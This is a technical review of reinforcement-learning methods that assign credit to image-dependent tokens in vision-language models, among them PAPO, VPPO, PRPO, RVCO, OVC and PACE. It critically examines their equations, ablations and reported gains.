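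Vision-SR1 computes separate advantages for the two passes to keep their rewards separate. In the published equations, however, the visual advantage multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the second pass, where the description is part of the prompt and so receives no credit. The description's tokens get the advantage of the original answer instead. If the code follows the equations, the correct reading in C still gets a negative advantage. In B, the second pass correctly adds 20 and 45 to get 65, but training penalizes it for the misreading in its prompt.

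On this reading, the second pass is mainly practice in answering from text, and the results are compatible with that. Vision-SR1 scored higher than training on answers alone in seven of eight comparisons, which covered four text-only benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 73.4% to 68.2% with the answer reward alone and to 70.8% with Vision-SR1. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 65.2% to 66.0% with the answer reward alone and to 68.6% with Vision-SR1.

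To test the method on images, Li, Yu and colleagues removed the visual reward and kept the output format.

| Average over seven image benchmarks | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.5% | 41.5% |
| Without the visual reward | 47.6% | 50.3% |
| Vision-SR1 | 48.8% | 52.2% |

The gains of 1.2 and 1.9 points are modest and hard to attribute, because the control removed the visual reward, the separate advantages and the training on second-pass text together. More than half of the larger model's gain comes from one benchmark, VisNumBench, where it scored 43.5% with the visual reward and 35.7% without. But another run without the visual reward, which differed from the control only in its prompt, scored 43.0% there, so the 35.7% may be a bad run. Vision-SR1 doesn't take much longer to train than standard GRPO. In a timing test on a 7-billion-parameter model, it took 13 hours, compared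 with 10.5 for GRPO.

Li, Yu and colleagues also measured how often a model answered correctly even though Gemini 2.5 Flash could not reach the answer from the model's description of the image. They call this the language shortcut rate and report that the visual reward lowered it from 10.1% to 9.8% in the larger model. But that model's figures for the seven benchmarks average 8.7% both with and without the reward. In the smaller model, the average fell from 9.1% to 8.4%. The name is also too strong, because a model that describes an image badly may still look at it while reasoning.

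A description is an imperfect substitute for an image. It can leave out a detail that the model saw and used, such as the exact curve of a line, so that a correct reading of the image earns no reward. It can also make the task easier. On the coloured-block task, a fine-tuned model named the most common colours far more reliably from its own written counts than from the images, so success in the second pass may partly reflect that the text is easier to use.

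The opposite failure is a description that gives away the answer. The model writes the description after seeing the question, and the instructions ask for enough detail to lead to the correct answer. A description such as "The bars are 30 and 45, which makes 75" meets that request and almost guarantees the visual reward. If the model learns to put its reasoning into the description, the visual reward duplicates the answer reward.

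One could instead reward a description only for how much it helps a model answer the question. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* tests a reward of this kind, in which a separate judge model answers from the description, and it increased the measured effect of both images and audio. But if the reward is just the judge's score with the description minus its score without it, the score without it is the same for every response to a question, so GRPO cancels it. Forbidding the description from stating the answer wouldn't work for every question either, because if the question is how high the left bar is, a correct reading of the image is the answer.

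## Can hiding parts of the image, or reading attention, show which words used it?

A missing image is an unusual input for the model, so many methods use a corrupted-image reference instead. The model re-scores its own response with part of the image hidden by black squares, blur or noise, and a word counts as visual if its probability changes.

### What a mask leaves visible

The most common way to hide parts of the image is to divide it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turn each one black with a fixed probability. Qwen2.5-VL builds each visual token from four squares of that size. If the two grids line up and each square has a 60% chance of turning black, only 13% of visual tokens lose all four squares, and 2.6% keep all four. The rest are partly black. The vision encoder also passes information between squares, so even a token from a fully black area can contain information about its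 surroundings.

How much a mask hides depends on how the picture presents a fact. A printed number that fits inside one square disappears 60% of the time, but the top edge of a bar that is eight squares wide disappears completely only 1.7% of the time. The model can usually still read the bar's height from the masked chart, so the word "30" gets a low score although it came entirely from the image. Removing the whole image would avoid this error. Masking measures dependence on details that the model can't recover from the rest of the picture, which is narrower than dependence on the image. The score also depends partly on chance, because one mask may hide a printed number that the next leaves visible.

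### PAPO: pushing two predictions apart

Perception-aware policy optimization (PAPO) is the method that Wang and colleagues proposed after their audit of a GRPO model's errors. It works as follows:

1. The model writes five responses to a question, and GRPO computes their advantages as usual.
2. A random mask hides about 60% of the image, and the model re-scores each response with the masked version.
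3. At every token, the program estimates the KL divergence between the two predictions.
4. The update maximizes the usual objective plus a small multiple of this divergence.

With $I_m$ for the masked image and $H$ for entropy, the objective is

$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I_m)\big) - \eta_1 H[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I)] - \eta_2 H[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I_m)].$$

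The weight $\gamma$ is 0.01 or 0.02. The entropy terms are optional for smaller models.

The divergence term does not depend on the reward. It applies equally to every token in right and wrong responses, so PAPO doesn't assign credit in the strict sense. It adds a second training objective that encourages the model to depend on the image.

The gradient shows what this goal encourages. Let $u$ be the log-probability of a written token with the real image minus its log-probability with the masked one. The standard estimate of the divergence is $e^{-u} - 1 + u$, and its slope is $1 - e^{-u}$, which has the same sign as $u$. The term therefore pushes each token further in the direction it already leans. If the real chart makes "30" more likely than the masked chart does, the gap in favour of "30" grows. The same happens to "20" if the model took that number from the wrong bar, because this misreading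 also came from the image. (The paper prints the probability ratio the other way up. Taken literally, its formula averages 5.35 in the earlier two-digit example, where the true divergence is 1.76, but the direction of the push is the same.)

The gap can also grow because the model gets worse at handling masked images, without any improvement in reading. The probability of "30" with the real image cannot exceed 1, but its probability with the masked image can keep shrinking. If the first stays at 0.9 while the second falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.001, the log-ratio rises from 2.2 to 4.5 to 6.8.

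Wang and colleagues found that the term can make training fail. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 49.9% with $\gamma$ at 0.02 and 34.4% with $\gamma$ at 0.04. The 7-billion-parameter version collapsed at 0.02 without a safeguard. Collapsed models wrote strings of words unrelated to the question, and the divergence varied 8.4 times as much across their tokens as in a normal GRPO model. Entropy rose with both the real and the masked image as training failed, so they added the two entropy penalties, which prevented the collapse at 0.02 but not at 0.04.

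A completely black image led to earlier collapse and helped less than a partly masked one. In the small model, with $\gamma$ at 0.01, the average was 49.3% with a 60% mask, 48.9% with an 80% mask and 48.5% with a black image, compared with 47.9% for GRPO.

### How much of PAPO's gain survives a fair baseline?

The overall improvements of 4.4% to 17.5% in the abstract are relative gains, and the highest comes from a comparison with a DAPO run that collapsed. The table's averages cover eight benchmarks, with the vision-centred part of MathVerse counted again as a ninth.

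| Model and baseline | Baseline | With PAPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% | 2.0 |
| 7B, GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% | 2.9 |
| 3B, GRPO without its KL penalty | 50.2% | 53.2% | 3.0 |
| 7B, GRPO without its KL penalty | 61.3% | 61.5% | 0.2 |
| 3B, DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% | 2.8 |
| 7B, DAPO (collapsed) | 55.0% | 63.2% | 8.2 |
| 7B, DAPO with an entropy penalty | 62.3% | 63.2% | 0.9 |

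For the 7-billion-parameter model, dropping GRPO's ordinary KL penalty raised the average by 2.5 points, almost as much as PAPO did. When both GRPO and PAPO dropped it, PAPO's lead shrank to 0.2 points. Adding an entropy penalty also removed most of PAPO's lead over DAPO. The case for PAPO is therefore stronger in the small model, where it gains two to three points over every baseline.

On a counting test with computer-generated scenes, the larger model scored 73.9% with GRPO and 89.8% with PAPO. This one benchmark accounts for 61% of PAPO's total gain on that model. The collapsed DAPO model, trained without masked images, scored 90.1% on the same test, so the gain doesn't require PAPO's objective.

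Pressure to use the image could make a model rely on irrelevant pictures. To test this, Wang and colleagues attached images of pure noise to text-only questions. The smaller model scored 40.7% with PAPO and 39.3% with GRPO, and the larger one scored 50.6% with PAPO and 50.8% with GRPO, so there was no sign that PAPO did harm.

### VPPO: updating only the most dependent words

*Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced visually-perceptive policy optimization (VPPO), which uses the comparison to decide where the existing reward goes. The mask blackens each square with a probability of 50%, and the divergence at each token becomes a fixed score $S_t$ that training does not try to increase. The scores affect the update twice.

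First, VPPO averages the scores over each response to get $\bar S_i$, and multiplies the response's advantage by

$$\alpha_i = 0.9 + (\beta_{\max} - 0.9)\,\frac{\bar S_i - \bar S_{\min}}{\bar S_{\max} - \bar S_{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are those of the current batch and $\beta_{\max}$ changes from batch to batch. If $\beta_{\max}$ were 1.1, the least image-dependent response would keep 90% of its advantage and the most dependent one would get 110%. Second, VPPO keeps only the 40% of tokens in each response with the highest scores. The others get no update at all.

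Huang and colleagues justify the first step by noting that a right answer may come from the image or from a guess. But the multiplier also applies to wrong answers, so a failed response that relied heavily on the image gets a larger penalty than one that ignored it. Like PGPO, VPPO would penalize the correct reading in response C of the chart example if "30" is among the selected tokens.

The proof that VPPO reduces noise shows that updating 40% of the tokens leaves about 40% of the variance, but it doesn't depend on the selected tokens being visual, so it would apply equally to a random 40%. It also leaves out the effect on the signal. If every token carried an equal share of the useful update, keeping 40% of them would reduce the signal to 40% but the noise, measured as a standard deviation, only to 63%. Selection helps if the discarded tokens carried mostly noise, which only an experiment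 can show.

### How few words depend on the image?

Huang and colleagues ran the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on the vision-centred part of MathVerse and scored how much each token depended on the image. The number of tokens fell roughly exponentially as the score rose.

They give no percentage of visual tokens, but the mean score per response, 0.09, limits it. Scores can't be negative, so on average at most 9% of a response's tokens can score 1 or more, and at most about 5% can reach the 1.76 of the two-digit example. The real shares may be lower. These limits apply only to this kind of mask, which misses facts that the model can still read from the visible squares.

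VPPO updates 40% of tokens because that setting worked well in tests, not because 40% of words were measured to be visual. In a response of 418 tokens, it selects 167, and on average no more than 38 of them can score 1 or more. In one of the paper's examples, the selected words include "circumference" and the angle 25, but also "Since" and "Therefore". Huang and colleagues interpret this as dependency spreading from visual facts to the logic that connects them. A simpler explanation is that a 40% quota has to include many words that barely depend on the image.

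### VPPO's results at two sizes

The models trained on ViRL39K, and the scores are averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, logic and other subjects.

| Training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 57.0% |
| GRPO | 53.1% | 62.6% |
| DAPO | 55.0% | 63.5% |
| VPPO | 57.5% | 64.6% |

The improvements of 19.2% and 7.6% in the paper's introduction are percentage-point gains over the untrained models. The gains over DAPO, which VPPO builds on, are 2.5 and 1.1 points. Extra training time doesn't explain the gain over DAPO at 7 billion parameters, because DAPO still scored 55.0% when it ran for as long as VPPO.

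Most of the benefit came from selecting tokens. In the smaller model, selection alone reached 57.1%, and weighting whole responses alone reached 56.3%. A softer version of the selection, which gave every token some weight, reached 56.2%. Selecting tokens by entropy reached at most 56.0%, so selecting them by dependency on the image worked somewhat better here.

The type of damage mattered less than one might expect. The average was 56.5% with noise and 56.4% with either blur or a plain gray canvas. A gray canvas removes all visual information, as a text-only reference does, yet it still produced 1.4 points of the 2.5-point gain.

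The formula for the score mattered much more. When Huang and colleagues scored tokens by how much the mask lowered the probability of the written word, the average fell to 50.3%, well below DAPO. They say this measure misses changes in the rest of the vocabulary, but the standard routine they used to estimate KL divergence also uses only the written word's probability. A more likely reason is that a word's probability can only fall by a large amount if it starts high. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 is a drop of 0.8, while a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 is a drop of 0.009, although the KL estimates are similar (1.31 and 1.40).

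Selecting by the drop therefore favours words that the model is already sure of, and such words barely move in an update.

The gains are also small compared with the effect of ordinary training settings. DAPO averaged 49.0% without an entropy penalty and 55.0% with the penalty that Huang and colleagues chose for both methods.

### Separating sight from noise

A word's probability may change under a mask because the word depends on what the mask hid, or because the prediction is unstable and any disturbance moves it. PRPO, from Li and colleagues, tries to tell these apart with a third pass, in which faint random noise leaves the content of the picture intact. If $S_t$ is the divergence caused by a heavy mask and $S'_t$ the divergence caused by the noise, the filtered score is

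$$x_t = S_t \cdot \max\!\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{S'_t}{S_t + \epsilon}\Big).$$

For a small constant $\epsilon$, this is simply $S_t - S'_t$, or zero if the noise had the larger effect. A token with scores of 2.0 and 0.1 keeps 1.9, while one with 2.0 and 1.8 keeps only 0.2. PRPO then multiplies the token's advantage by

$$w_t = 0.1 + \frac{3.9}{1 + e^{-2(x_t - \mu)}},$$

an S-shaped curve between 0.1 and 4, with the threshold $\mu$ at the 25th percentile of the filtered scores.

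By Li and colleagues' own measurements, the curve gives the most visual words only about twice the weight of the least visual ones. This is a gentler effect than their description of it as suppressing background words and amplifying visual ones. They found that the vast majority of tokens score below 0.1, so $\mu$ must also lie below 0.1. A token that ignores the image completely then gets a weight between 1.86 and 2.05, so no word comes near the lower limit of 0.1, and no token can get more than 4.

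The contrast would be sharper if the code rescaled the scores first, and one result suggests that it might. Moving the threshold from the 25th to the 40th percentile cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 61.9% to 47.2%, which is hard to explain if both thresholds lie between 0 and 0.1. Removing the noise filter had a modest effect, lowering the average over a slightly different set of scores from 62.5% to 61.2%.

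Gao and colleagues turn the same two comparisons into training goals, as PAPO does. Their differential visual reasoning policy (DVRP) adds a masking term that pushes predictions with the real and masked images apart, and a noise term that pulls predictions with the real and noisy images together. The masking term gives no benefit to a model that ignores the image, while the noise term penalizes a model that reacts to every disturbance. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL trained with GRPO averaged 65.4% over mathematical and medical benchmarks. Adding the masking term raised this to 68.1%, adding the noise term raised it to 67.0%, and adding both raised it to 69.7%, a gain almost exactly equal to the sum of the separate gains.

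The right amount of image corruption depended on the subject. For mathematics, Gao and colleagues masked 60% of the image and added strong noise. For medical images, they masked 20% and added milder noise to preserve small signs of disease.

### Why attention is an uncertain guide

Finding visual words from attention weights seems to take less computation, because the model already produces the weights. A method could give more credit to words with high attention to the image and skip the second pass.

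The objection is that attending to a visual token is not the same as using its content. A visual token contributes its attention weight multiplied by its value, the vector that holds its content. If values were single numbers, a token with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0.1 would contribute 0.05, while one with a weight of 0.05 and a value of 10 would contribute 0.5, ten times as much. Later layers may also discard the contribution. Information from the image can also reach the response indirectly, if the question's tokens attend to the image in one layer and the response's tokens attend to the question in the next. The response would then depend on the image even though it attends to the image little directly.

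PAPO's experiments give a small example of how little attention can reveal. Wang and colleagues trained one version with random masks and another with masks over the most salient regions, which they located using the attention of a separate vision model. Random masks worked better, but the two 7-billion-parameter models differed little in how evenly they spread their attention over the image. They scored 0.946 and 0.940 on Geometry3K, where 1 means perfectly even.

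An intervention is a better test of causal use because it changes something in the model and checks whether the prediction changes. The agent experiments used interventions to show that attention can affect answers, but they did not show that the words with the most attention are the ones that used the image.

CFPO, from Yu and colleagues, combines the two approaches by using attention to choose what to hide and then measuring the effect. Inside the attention layers, it finds the pairs of question token and image token whose attention weight is more than two standard deviations above the mean. At most a fifth of the pairs can qualify, whatever the distribution of weights. CFPO replaces the image content in these pairs with the average content of all image tokens, and trains the model so that its predictions with the replacement differ from its predictions without it.

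In Yu and colleagues' equations, the replacement affects only what the question tokens read from the image. The response tokens can still read every part of the image directly, so the equations don't support the paper's description of the altered prediction as blind and driven purely by language. If the code follows the equations, CFPO measures how much the model relies on image information that reaches the response through the question tokens, rather than on the image as a whole.

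### Testing one region against others

*Evidence-RL* (2026) proposes a test of whether the model relied on the right part of the picture, which masking a random region can't show. For each sampled response, the method takes a region likely to contain the evidence, such as the box around an object, and several control regions of similar size elsewhere. It replaces the visual tokens in one region at a time with the mean of their neighbours, and records how far the log-probability of the response falls.

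If $s_{\text{ev}}$ is the fall for the evidence region, and $\bar s$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the falls for the controls, the evidence margin is

$$m = \tanh\!\Big(\frac{s_{\text{ev}} - \bar s}{\sigma}\Big).$$

This design controls for general sensitivity to damage, which should affect all regions about equally. The margin then enters the reward. With $R$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

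$$R_{\text{train}} = \frac{R}{2}\Big(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\Big) + 0.1\,m.$$

A right answer gets a reward of 0.5 if its margin is zero, 0.90 if its margin is 0.2 and 0.10 if its margin is −0.2. Since the margin differs between responses to the same question, GRPO's normalization doesn't cancel its effect. In a check on counting questions, 90% of groups contained responses with the same answer but different rewards, compared with 5% on questions about whether an object was present.

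The formula can rank a wrong answer above a right one, although the paper states that correctness remains the dominant influence. If neutralizing the evidence region matters one standard deviation less than neutralizing an average control, the margin is −0.76 and a right answer earns −0.08, while a wrong answer with a margin of zero earns 0. This could happen to a sound answer if the box is in the wrong place. The boxes come from object labels in COCO, a collection of annotated photographs, and nobody marks which object each question needs.

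*Evidence-RL* also assigns credit only to whole responses. It can favour a correct answer that relied on the evidence over one that didn't, but every word in the favoured response still gets the same advantage.

### What the headline gains compare

Some percentages in these papers are percentage-point gains and others are relative gains. Most compare the trained model with the untrained one, so they include any gain that ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced.

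| Method and model | Headline | What it means | Lead over the best rival tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRPO, 3B | 23.3% | points over the untrained model | 1.9 points |
| PRPO, 7B | 21.1% | points over the untrained model | 1.7 points |
| DVRP, 3B | 67.6% | relative to the untrained model (25.3 points) | 1.3 points |
| DVRP, 7B | 40.5% | relative to the untrained model (20.1 points) | 2.5 points |
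| *Evidence-RL*, 7B | 5.94 | points over the untrained model | 3.1 points |

All five models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The studies use different sets of benchmarks, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. CFPO's abstract reports gains of 3.17% to 6.25% over standard reinforcement learning and 1.32% to 2.13% over PAPO, without specifying whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

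Some of the baselines are misleadingly weak. Li and colleagues list eight scores for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, all of which match the run that collapsed in PAPO's experiments. PRPO's apparent lead of 11.9 points over DAPO is therefore uninformative, and its lead over VPPO is better evidence of how well it works.

Gao and colleagues write that they reproduced every baseline in the same environment, but five of their six mathematics scores for DAPO also match the collapsed run's to one decimal place. If their DAPO model was that run or one like it, that might help explain their odd finding that it did slightly better without images.

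### The cost of a second look

These methods all add computation to every training step but don't slow the model down after training. VPPO is among those that add the least. It uses its scores only to set weights, so it needs one extra pass over finished responses and no gradient through that pass. This increased training time by about 10%, from 15.5 to 17.0 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 91.2 to 100.3 hours for the 32-billion-parameter model.

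PAPO lengthened the average training step from 361 to 428 seconds in the small model (19%) and from 259 to 367 seconds in the larger one (42%). The extra pass accounts for only about 50 seconds of the increase in each. Much of the rest probably comes from computing gradients through the masked pass, which PAPO needs because it also trains the model to change its predictions when the image is masked.

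PRPO and DVRP each need two extra passes, one for the mask and one for the noise. *Evidence-RL* needs one for the evidence region and one for each control region, so a more reliable estimate of the model's general sensitivity to damage takes more computation per response.

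## Is a word that depends on the image a word that earned the reward?

VPPO, PGPO and PRPO give a larger share of the update to words that depend on the image. But a misreading can depend on the image just as a correct reading does. If the model looks at the wrong bar and writes "20", hiding the chart may change the probability of "20" as much as it would have changed the probability of a correct "30".

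### Misreadings depend on the image too

Zhang and Liao measured visual dependency and next-token entropy in their 12,800 responses. Entropy fell as dependency rose in responses with right answers, but stayed high at every level of dependency in responses with wrong answers, so in those the image changed the model's predictions without making them more certain. Wrong responses also had a larger share of their tokens at the lowest levels of dependency. Dependency therefore correlates with success to some extent, but too weakly to show which words were right.

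They then searched the incorrect responses for tokens whose dependency and entropy were more than three standard deviations from the same token's usual values in correct responses. These outliers made up 7.64% of the tokens. Annotators examined 200 of them and classed 68.5% as perception errors and 18.8% as reasoning errors. Without labels for ordinary tokens from the same responses, it's hard to tell how unusual those shares are.

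Zhang and Liao's training method, TPAE, lowers the advantage of outliers. If $M$ is a token's distance from the usual pattern in standard deviations, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, the new advantage is

$$\hat A + \sigma\big(\min(0,\,3.03-M)\big) - \tfrac12 .$$

The penalty is zero up to a distance of 3.03 and approaches 0.5 beyond it. Because TPAE subtracts the penalty instead of multiplying by a weight, it can turn a small positive advantage negative. In a group of 16 with 14 right answers, each right response has an advantage of 0.38, and an extreme outlier in one of them would end up at about −0.12. TPAE can punish a misreading in a successful response this way. But it never raises an advantage, so it can't help response C of the chart example, where the model read both bars correctly and then added them wrongly.

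TPAE improved the seven-benchmark average of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL by 3.8 points over GRPO and 3.7 over DAPO. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the gains were 2.3 and 2.5.

### What a positive weight can change

Because the weights in VPPO, PGPO and PRPO are never negative, a larger weight increases both the penalty on the correct reading in response C and the +1 that the same reading earned in response A. With the success rates invented for the chart example, a correct reading received about +0.8 on average and roughly +1 or −1 in each response. Tripling its weight changes these to about +2.4 and roughly ±3. The average is still positive, as it should be, but the signal-to-noise ratio for that word doesn't change.

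A weight based only on how much a word depends on the image therefore acts like a higher learning rate for visual words. It may help if the other words mostly add noise to the parameters they share, but it doesn't help the model tell a correct reading from a misreading. The weight has to depend partly on the outcome to do that. Three methods from October 2026 differ in whether and how their weights take the outcome into account.

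### RVCO: dividing up a fixed total

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Visual Credit Optimization*, fix the total credit of a response and change only how the tokens share it. Their method, RVCO, hides each patch of the image with a probability of 50% and scores the written tokens with the same estimate as PGPO. It compresses the scores with a logarithm, subtracts the response's median and divides by the spread of the middle half of the values. With $z_t$ for the result, each token gets a gate

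$$g_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z_t-\lambda}{0.12}\right),$$

where RVCO chooses $\lambda$ so that the gates of a response with $T$ tokens add up to $m$, which is 40% of $T$ (rounded up). The weight is then

$$w_t = \frac{m\,(0.05+0.95\,g_t)}{0.05\,T+0.95\,m}.$$

In a response of 1,000 tokens, the weights always add up to 400. A token well above the threshold gets a weight of 0.93, and one well below it gets 0.047, about a twentieth as much. RVCO is in effect a softer version of VPPO, which trains on 40% of the tokens and ignores the rest. Ye, Li and colleagues had criticized VPPO for switching tokens on or off instead of weighting them by degree. However, when Huang and colleagues tried a softer version of VPPO, it scored lower than their original.

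RVCO cannot exempt the correct reading in response C from the penalty. If "30" scores high, its weight is more than twice the average of 0.4, so it receives a larger share of the penalty than under GRPO.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO averaged 59.2% over seven benchmarks, VPPO 65.7% and RVCO 66.8%. Across six models, RVCO beat VPPO by 1.0 to 2.1 points. Qiu and colleagues say they count a question as correct if any of eight attempts is right, but the figures may be ordinary average accuracies. Random guessing among four options would score 90% by that rule, yet the untrained model scored 50.1% on LogicVista, a multiple-choice benchmark.

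The ablations on Qwen3-VL-8B removed one component at a time.

| Version of RVCO | Average |
|---|---|
| Complete | 66.8% |
| Scores not rescaled within the response | 65.5% |
| Gates computed independently, then scaled to the same total | 64.5% |
| Weights that average 1 instead of 0.4 | 64.2% |
| No minimum weight | 63.0% |

Two of these drops in score are suspiciously large. Making the weights average 1 lowered the score by 2.6 points, although it only multiplies every weight by 2.5. The optimizer, AdamW, divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so a constant factor should make almost no difference unless it triggers the limit on gradient size.

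Removing the minimum weight lowered the score on MathVerse from 84.4% to 80.9%. But when Qiu and colleagues varied the 0.05 in the formula from 0.01 to 0.09, that score changed by only 0.2 points. It's hard to see why the step from 0.01 to zero should matter so much more. If chance differences between training runs explain the larger drop, those differences exceed most of RVCO's leads over VPPO.

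### OVC: comparing successes with failures

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem that response C illustrates. Their method, outcome-conditioned visual credit (OVC), doesn't hide the image. It takes the internal vector $h_t$ from which the model predicts a token and compares it with the average vector of the image tokens, $g_{\text{img}}$, and of the rest of the prompt, $g_{\text{ctx}}$:

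$$\rho_t = \cos(h_t, g_{\text{img}}) - \cos(h_t, g_{\text{ctx}}).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so $\rho_t$ is high when the model's state resembles the image more than the surrounding text. (OVC first rescales the coordinates by how much they vary within the response.)

OVC joins $\rho_t$ to a version of $h_t$ that shrinks when the model is sure of its token, which gives a combined vector $z_t$. Across a batch, it averages these vectors separately over responses with positive advantages, $\mu_+$, and with negative advantages, $\mu_-$. The evidence for a token is

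$$e_t = \lVert z_t-\mu_-\rVert^2 - \lVert z_t-\mu_+\rVert^2,$$

with each coordinate scaled by its usual variation. This is positive when the token looks more like those in successful responses. If successful and failed responses have the same average affinity to the image, affinity has no direct effect on the evidence. If the failed ones have more, affinity counts against a token.

With $c$ for the sign of the response's advantage and $\tau_c$ for a scale computed from the batch, the weight before normalization is

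$$0.8 + 0.4\,\sigma(c\,e_t/\tau_c).$$

OVC then divides the weights by their average over the batch. In a failed response, a token that resembles those in successful responses gets a smaller penalty, which is the right change for response C. But with the limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the published settings for one of the models, the normalized weight cannot fall below 0.67, so OVC can reduce the penalty on a correct reading but not remove it.

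It also has little information about whether the reading is correct, because the two averages pool tokens from hundreds of responses to different questions. The averages can capture what successful responses tend to have in common, such as confidence, but they contain no direct information about the height of the left bar in this chart.

Han and colleagues built OVC on group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a method related to GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. They also compared OVC with DelTA, which contrasts successes with failures but uses no measure of the image. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

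| Training | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 59.2% |
| GSPO | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| VPPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| DelTA | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| OVC | 60.7% | 64.0% |

DelTA achieves slightly more than half of OVC's gain over GSPO without measuring the image. In the ablation on the larger model, however, removing $\rho_t$ lowered OVC's score on four of the benchmarks from 62.72% to 60.52%, barely above GSPO's 60.42%. The ablation omits two benchmarks, including MMMU, where DelTA had its largest gain. OVC's gain was 1.9 points on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.8 and 1.7 points when Han and colleagues added it to GRPO and DAPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

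### PACE: telling the model the answer

PACE, introduced in *Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses the known answer to judge each token. A recent copy of the model re-scores the response four times, once for each combination of answer and image in the prompt. The answer is either the correct one or a wrong one from another response in the group, and the image is either present or has its vectors replaced with zeros. In the chart example, the two answers could be 75 and 65.

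Let $\ell_t^{+,V}$ be the log-probability of token $t$ with the correct hint and the image, $\ell_t^{-,V}$ the same with the wrong hint, and $\varnothing$ mark the passes without the image. PACE computes

$$\Delta_t = \ell_t^{+,V}-\ell_t^{-,V},\qquad \bar\Delta_t = \ell_t^{+,\varnothing}-\ell_t^{-,\varnothing},\qquad c_t = 1.5\,\Delta_t+0.5\,\bar\Delta_t .$$

A positive $c_t$ means that the token fits the correct answer better than the wrong one. PACE raises $e$ to the power $c_t$ in a successful response and $-c_t$ in a failed one, limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2, and rescales it to average 1 over the response. With $\tilde w_t$ for this value, the final weight is

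$$w_t = (1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\tilde w_t .$$

The mixing rate $\lambda$ lies between 0.15 and 0.65. It is higher when the copy predicts the response much better with both the correct hint and the image than in the other three passes.

PACE can distinguish the two readings in the chart example. If "30" is more likely with the hint of 75 than with the hint of 65, it gets a smaller penalty in response C, and "20" probably gets a larger one in response B. But the limits keep the effect small. At the median $\lambda$ of 0.40, if most other tokens are neutral, "30" still gets 92% of its original penalty. The lowest weight the formula allows is 0.78.

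A token can fit the answer without fitting the image. If the model misreads two values as 35 and 40, which add up to 75, the hint of 75 makes 40 more likely once the model has written 35, so PACE would probably increase the reward for the second misreading.

One of the paper's examples shows how uncertain the judgment can be. The model reads 58.09% and 44.00% from a chart, averages them to 51.045 and answers 51.05, but the reference answer is 51.04. PACE concentrates the penalty on the two readings. Zhang, Huang and colleagues say the error is in either the readings or the rounding. If the error is in the rounding, PACE increased the penalty on two correct readings.

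The results are averages over five benchmarks, with eight answers to each question.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | VPPO | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.1% | 54.8% | 57.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.1% | 43.7% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 46.0% | 46.9% | 47.4% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34.0% | 35.3% | 37.0% | 38.2% |

On the smallest model, RLSD scored 38.8%, better than PACE. Like PACE, it re-scores the response with the correct answer in the prompt, but it doesn't use a wrong hint or a pass without the image.

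The ablations on Qwen3-VL-8B suggest that the hints matter more than the image. Using only the passes with the image ($c_t=\Delta_t$) gave 57.7%, compared with 58.5% for the full method. PACE adds the contrast computed without the image, so for the same $\Delta_t$, a token that fits the answer even without the image scores higher than one that needs it. Subtracting that contrast instead gave 57.3%, but with a fixed $\lambda$, subtracting did best, by 0.5 points.

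When the difference between the passes with and without the image replaced the contrast between hints, the average fell to 51.1%, below the untrained model. This doesn't test VPPO's rule, because it reduces the penalty on image-supported tokens in failed responses, whereas VPPO concentrates the penalty there. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to drift. The difference grew from 0.20 to 0.42 during training, so more tokens hit the upper limit and their weights became equal. But equal weights would turn the method back into GRPO, which scored 54.8%, so something else must have caused the rest of the drop.

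### Does it matter which words get the weight?

A method can outperform uniform credit without identifying the words that earned the reward. Uneven weights might help training in some other way, or the run might have gone well by chance. Shuffling the same weights among the words tests whether the choice of words matters, because the weights stay just as uneven.

Han and colleagues ran this control for OVC on Qwen3-VL-8B, along with two other ways of assigning the same total weight.

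| Assignment of weights | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Uniform (GSPO) | 60.42% |
| OVC | 62.72% |
| OVC's weights, shuffled within each response | 59.85% |
| Every word gets its response's average weight | 61.16% |
| Largest weights to the words with the most affinity to the image | 61.54% |

The shuffled version scored 2.87 points below OVC, which is the most direct evidence in these papers that the choice of words matters. Ranking words by affinity to the image produced about half of OVC's gain, so a purely visual ranking may have some value too.

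The table also gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Han and colleagues prove that, at any one update, shuffling the weights has the same effect on average as giving every word its response's average weight. By the argument used for PGPO, weights between 0.8 and 1.2 add at most about 4% to the noise. The two versions should therefore score about the same, but they differ by 1.31 points. If most of that difference is chance, OVC's 2.30-point gain over uniform weights is less than twice a difference that chance alone can produce.

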